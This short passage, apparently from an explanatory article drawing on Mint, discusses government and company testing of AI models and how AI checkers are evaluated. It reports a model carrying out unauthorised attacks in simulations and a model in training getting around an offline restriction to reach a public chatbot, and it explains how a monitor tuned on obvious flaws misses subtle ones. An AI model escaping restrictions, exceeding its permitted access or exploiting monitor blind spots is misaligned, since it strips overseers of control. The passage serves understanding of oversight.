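Governments can also test models. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's earlier model, was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute is independent of OpenAI but cannot block a release. OpenAI's own testers depend on the company, but their findings led it to shelve a release.

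A checker owned by an AI developer can also catch errors that the developer wants to know about. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. The training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitor had no independence from OpenAI, but the company had good reason to want the alert and acted on it, though slowly.

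An AI checker is much easier to test than a legislature. A developer can give a checker 1,000 deliberately flawed proposals in an afternoon and count how many it approves, or let an outsider do so, whereas nobody can run this test on a parliament. The result is useful only if the planted flaws resemble those the proposing system leaves in. Suppose a checker catches 98 per cent of careless slips and 20 per cent of subtle flaws. On a test with 90 slips and 10 subtle flaws, it catches about 90 of the 100. If the proposing system has already removed most of its own slips, leaving 10 slips and 90 subtle flaws, the same checker catches about 28.
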